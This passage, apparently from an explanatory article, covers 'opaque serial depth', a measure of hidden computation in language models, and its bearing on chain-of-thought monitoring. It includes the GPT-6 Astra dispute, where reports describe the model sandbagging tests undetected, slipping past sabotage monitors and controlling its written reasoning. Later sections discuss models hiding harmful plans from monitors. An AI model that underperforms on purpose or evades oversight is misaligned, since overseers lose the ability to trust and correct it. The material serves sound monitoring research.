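The second hidden layer and the output each add four products, which takes two rounds. The total is 9 steps.

### Bounds for Gemma models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the bound by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that calculates it from a model's code. The last two columns give the results for the longest text each model accepts.

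| Model | Formula | By hand | By program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The length of the text has little effect on the number of steps. Going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds only 40 steps, because only 4 of the 1B model's 26 layers attend to the whole text, while the others attend to a window of 512 tokens.

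The program takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours, but the program's results are 27% to 29% higher because it follows the code as written. In a typical case, the code adds a constant to a sum of six products. The program counts one step for the products, three for the sum and one for the constant. A person would notice that the constant can be a seventh term in the sum, which still takes three steps, and would count four steps in total instead of five.

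The paper also reports running the program on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion weights in use per token. The result was 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and the paper suggests that experts probably reduce depth. The comparison is weak because that model has only 28 layers and Gemma has 48. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite pattern in the Gemma 4 family, where the same program gave 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model, 26B A4B, and 13,750 for the larger 31B model, which has no experts. The program may be counting steps in the expert code that a better circuit would avoid, so these numbers don't settle whether experts reduce depth.

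### Growth in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derive how opaque serial depth grows for several designs. The last column gives an example with 100 layers, a width of 8,192, a text of 2²⁰ tokens (about a million) and 10,000 steps of hidden reasoning. Its values leave out constant factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Design | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | L(log T + log d) | 3,300 |
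| Recurrent network | (L + T) log d | 13.6 million |
| Continuous thoughts, n of them | nL(log T + log d) | 33 million |
| Hidden states saved and reread across conversations | no limit | – |

In a recurrent network, an opaque path can run up through the layers and across tokens, so it can be as long as the text. Continuous thoughts also let the path return to the first layer. The third row assumes that nobody can read these thoughts, which may be too pessimistic if a tool like the logit lens can translate them into words.

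The recurrent row doesn't apply to every model that carries a running state, because opaque serial depth is a property of the function, however the hardware computes it. Mamba normally updates its state one token at a time, but it has an equivalent parallel form that takes only a logarithmic number of extra steps. An earlier version of the Sheffield paper, which Redwood Research posted on its blog in September 2026, therefore gives Mamba only a moderately higher opaque serial depth than a comparable Transformer.

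### A rule for what counts as readable

The definition leaves the choice of readable points to the user. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a fixed rule that people can apply before a model is trained. A point counts as readable if:

- pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which includes code and images as well as prose
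- it can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining
- nobody has since changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data

Training also can't send an error signal back through the tokens, as it does through hidden states. Otherwise small adjustments could turn them into arbitrary codes that suit the next layer. Here is how the rule applies to some existing and proposed designs:

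| What the model passes on | Readable? |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning that has become garbled during training | Yes |
| A draft that the model revises repeatedly, if it passes on only tokens | Yes |
| New tokens that have no meaning in any human language | No |
| An average of several token vectors | No |
| Hidden states saved to a long-term memory | No |
| Updates to the model's own weights while it works on an answer | No |

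The first row is deliberate, though it looks like a mistake. Whether reasoning stays legible depends on how training goes, so under a rule that required legibility, a developer couldn't know in advance what depth a planned model would have. Such a rule would also encourage developers to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it less honest.

The last condition in the rule closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn hidden states into long passages of text and another to turn the passages back into hidden states. Placing these networks between two forward passes would make the model appear to reason in text. But if the second network recovered the hidden states almost perfectly, the model would work almost exactly as it would if they were fed back directly, and the text could be an arbitrary code.

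### The Redwood formula

Sheffield and colleagues also change the circuits. Each gate can compute any function from two 32-bit numbers to one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. They prefer a fixed limit because "polynomial in the number of weights" is meaningful only for a family of ever larger networks, not for one model.

For a standard Transformer with L layers, width d and context length T, the depth is then roughly

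L × (4 log₂d + log₂T + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. Most of this comes from adding up long lists, since each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum. The formula assumes attention heads of 128 numbers, a feed-forward step four times as wide as the hidden state, and attention over the whole text.

A model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, reading a text of 2²⁰ tokens, has log₂d = 13 and log₂T = 20. Each layer takes 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps, so the model has a depth of 8,900 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add 100 steps, doubling the width would add 400, and doubling the number of layers would add 8,900.

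The team also counted the steps for Gemma 3 1B in detail. Its 22 layers that read a 512-token window take 73 steps each, 45 for attention and 28 for the feed-forward step. Its 4 layers that read the whole text take 79 each. Choosing the output token takes another 32, so the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. The general formula gives 1,976.

Google DeepMind's figure for the same model is 4,490. Redwood's calculation uses more permissive gates. It also packs two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value, so the first level of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. In addition, it merges successive operations into one gate and calculates rescaling factors in parallel with other work. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but depths are comparable only when they are calculated by the same method. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer with a secret architecture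 report its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public architecture.

### Open models and two exceptions

By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth rose roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of weights each token uses. If those weights grow as the square root of training compute, as a scaling study recommends, depth grows as about the 1/8 power of compute. That is close to the 0.12 power that Fahim and Karim found for the best number of layers. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would raise depth by 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years.

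DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are both much deeper than their layer counts suggest, for different reasons. DeepSeek's model balances the small matrices that mix its running vectors by rescaling their rows and columns in turn. This takes about 100 steps and happens twice in each of the 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each balancing calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that their definition goes wrong here, but ignoring the rescaling shortens the longest path by only 25%, because other long paths remain.

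K3 is a harder case because its linear attention, like Mamba, has a parallel version, but one that needs more steps than ordinary attention. Sheffield and colleagues think this makes K3 somewhat more worrying for monitoring than an ordinary Transformer of its size, though probably less so than if it had reached the same depth by stacking layers.

### Total depth and opaque depth

Suppose the example model, which has a depth of 8,900 per pass, writes 1,000 tokens. The table shows the longest possible chain over the whole text and the longest part of it that passes through no readable token.

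| Design | Total depth | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 8.9 million | 8,900 |
| The same stack, run twice per token | 17.8 million | 17,800 |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 8.9 million | 8.9 million |

Latent feedback leaves the total unchanged because the model still makes 1,000 passes of the same depth. But the opaque chain, which restarts at each token in the ordinary Transformer, can now continue through the hidden states across all 1,000 passes.

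At the rate it has grown in open models, opaque depth would take three to four years to double. A model with latent feedback doubles it by the second token. The model may still write useful reasoning, and the feedback may carry little important information, but the depth limit no longer guarantees that a long chain of reasoning appears in the text.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, is the clearest example of how much the measurement depends on which points are treated as readable. It fills a block of positions, called the canvas, with random tokens, then revises the whole block for up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

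If nobody can read those vectors, the rounds form one opaque chain. Engels and colleagues put its depth at up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the ordinary Gemma 4 model's 21,235. If people can read what passes between rounds, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The multi-round model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the larger figure is about three times too high in practice.

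To find out which figure is fairer, the researchers limited what the vectors could carry. Scores on maths, science and coding tests didn't fall when each vector could represent only the tokens with a probability above 3%, or only the eight most likely. Even in the first round, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% cutoff matched or resembled the final token at that position or one nearby. The vectors therefore seem to carry mostly readable information.

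The intermediate rounds can still contain reasoning that the final text lacks. In one test, the model had to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. It sometimes wrote the 3 and used it to calculate later numbers before replacing it with "Gold", so the digit was visible in the intermediate rounds but not in the final answer.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally easy to monitor on a set of tests. But most of the answers ran over several canvases, and the model passes information from one canvas to the next in ordinary text. Engels and colleagues caution that the result depends on how this particular model was built, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could make its vectors much harder to read. Redwood's rule never counts the vectors as readable, because pretraining gave no meaning to a mixture of tokens, so it would assign DiffusionGemma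 the high figure. The rule needs no experiments, but here it classifies the vectors as opaque even though experiments suggest people can mostly read them.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that recurrent depth, also called looping, improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to the article, this wasn't necessarily a significant issue for Astra itself, but people inside and outside OpenAI worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

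The reaction was quick. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood that Astra's looping was limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning. But the main fear was that OpenAI or its competitors would extend the loops until models did nearly all their reasoning in hidden states.

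The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki's reply to the report. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and warned against a race into unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, called this great news. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, thanked Pachocki for keeping depth low but still saw a race to the bottom and called for an industry-wide standard.

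If the statement is accurate, it rules out the designs that critics feared most, because feedback through hundreds of tokens would multiply depth by hundreds rather than by two. The statement is less informative about smaller changes. Outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers, and Pachocki didn't say how OpenAI measures depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

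OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and it rated Astra better aligned than Sol overall.

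Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to the essay, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the maths problems Astra can solve without written reasoning take people about 30 minutes. The essay's author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from the model's general ability. The institute warned that the estimate could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

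People disagree about whether loops caused any of this. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, attributes the drop to greater intelligence rather than to a change in architecture or direct training pressure on the written reasoning. Korbak found that control over the reasoning rose during Astra's reinforcement learning. Across several generations of models, it also correlated strongly with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The essay's author doubts that this explains everything, because the drop is larger than past trends would predict. Earlier OpenAI research had also found that reinforcement learning reduced such control.

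Korbak's correlation doesn't rule out an effect of loops, because looping is one way to make a model better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A cleaner test would compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops. Outsiders can't easily run even simpler tests, because OpenAI doesn't offer a public version of Astra with reasoning turned off.

Raschka treats Astra's architecture as rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. A researcher known as xuan similarly argued that loops don't remove the chain of thought but let a model do somewhat more in each pass, as adding layers would. This account of the mechanism is correct. A looped model can write as much as any other, but it needs to write less to solve a problem of a given depth, so a monitor may see less of the work.

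### What OpenAI has disclosed since

After the dispute, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, which says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning. All three reasons could apply to a model without loops.

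OpenAI had also promised more details of Astra's architecture. On September 9 it updated the system card's sections on alignment tests and on models that reason about how they will be graded. In their November paper, Sheffield and colleagues still relied on press reports and Pachocki's statement to describe Astra's depth.

Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report how easy their models are to monitor. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office. The policy analyst Dean Ball considered the claims about Astra false, but the dispute led him to call for laws that would let independent experts examine architectures and report to the government and the public.

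Developers also have an incentive to make models deeper. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that more depth makes training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and project a gain of 3.1 times at 10²⁶. They argue that turning every intermediate result into language is wasteful. If they are right, developers who keep opaque depth low will need more computing power for the same results.

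### Objections to the measure

All the published depths are upper bounds. A low bound proves that the model's output can be computed without a longer chain, but a high bound may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit. If one model's bound is twice another's, the first isn't necessarily deeper, as the figures for Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also see a risk that the measured depth will be misleadingly low, because the circuits of permitted size may include a strange shallow one that computes what a latent-reasoning model does. They suggest that practical decisions should perhaps consider only circuits that experts find natural.

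Choosing which points count as readable takes judgement, and the choice can change the result far more than any of these refinements. Redwood's rule makes the choice more predictable but doesn't test whether anyone can understand the text, so it would assign the same low depth to a model that reasons in plain English and to one whose reasoning has become gibberish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Transformers can in principle hide a computation in innocent-looking text, and expect that training a model specifically to do so would eventually succeed.

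Depth does not measure ability either. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on chained facts and better on maths, although nothing suggests that their depths differ much. The studies of Llama and Qwen models found that a model may use only some of its layers for long chains. Vegesna and Dahal therefore measure how many layers a model uses, with a logit-lens test similar to one that Hu and colleagues used. The test needs a trained model, and Vegesna and Dahal call such measures imperfect. Opaque serial depth depends only on the model's design, so a developer can calculate it before training.

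Sheffield and colleagues decided against using a model's ability without written reasoning as the main measure, because the result depends on how hard testers work to bring the ability out, and because a model might underperform on purpose. They recommend tracking this ability alongside opaque depth. They also propose counting the total operations in any group of AI models that exchange hidden states, since many connected agents could do far more unseen computation than a single agent with the same opaque depth.

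Even a perfect measure of the computation between readable tokens would leave a gap in the argument for monitoring. OpenAI concludes from its tests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan and work out only the rest internally. The depth limit forces a model to write out long reasoning, but a monitor can recognise the plan only if the written steps look suspicious.
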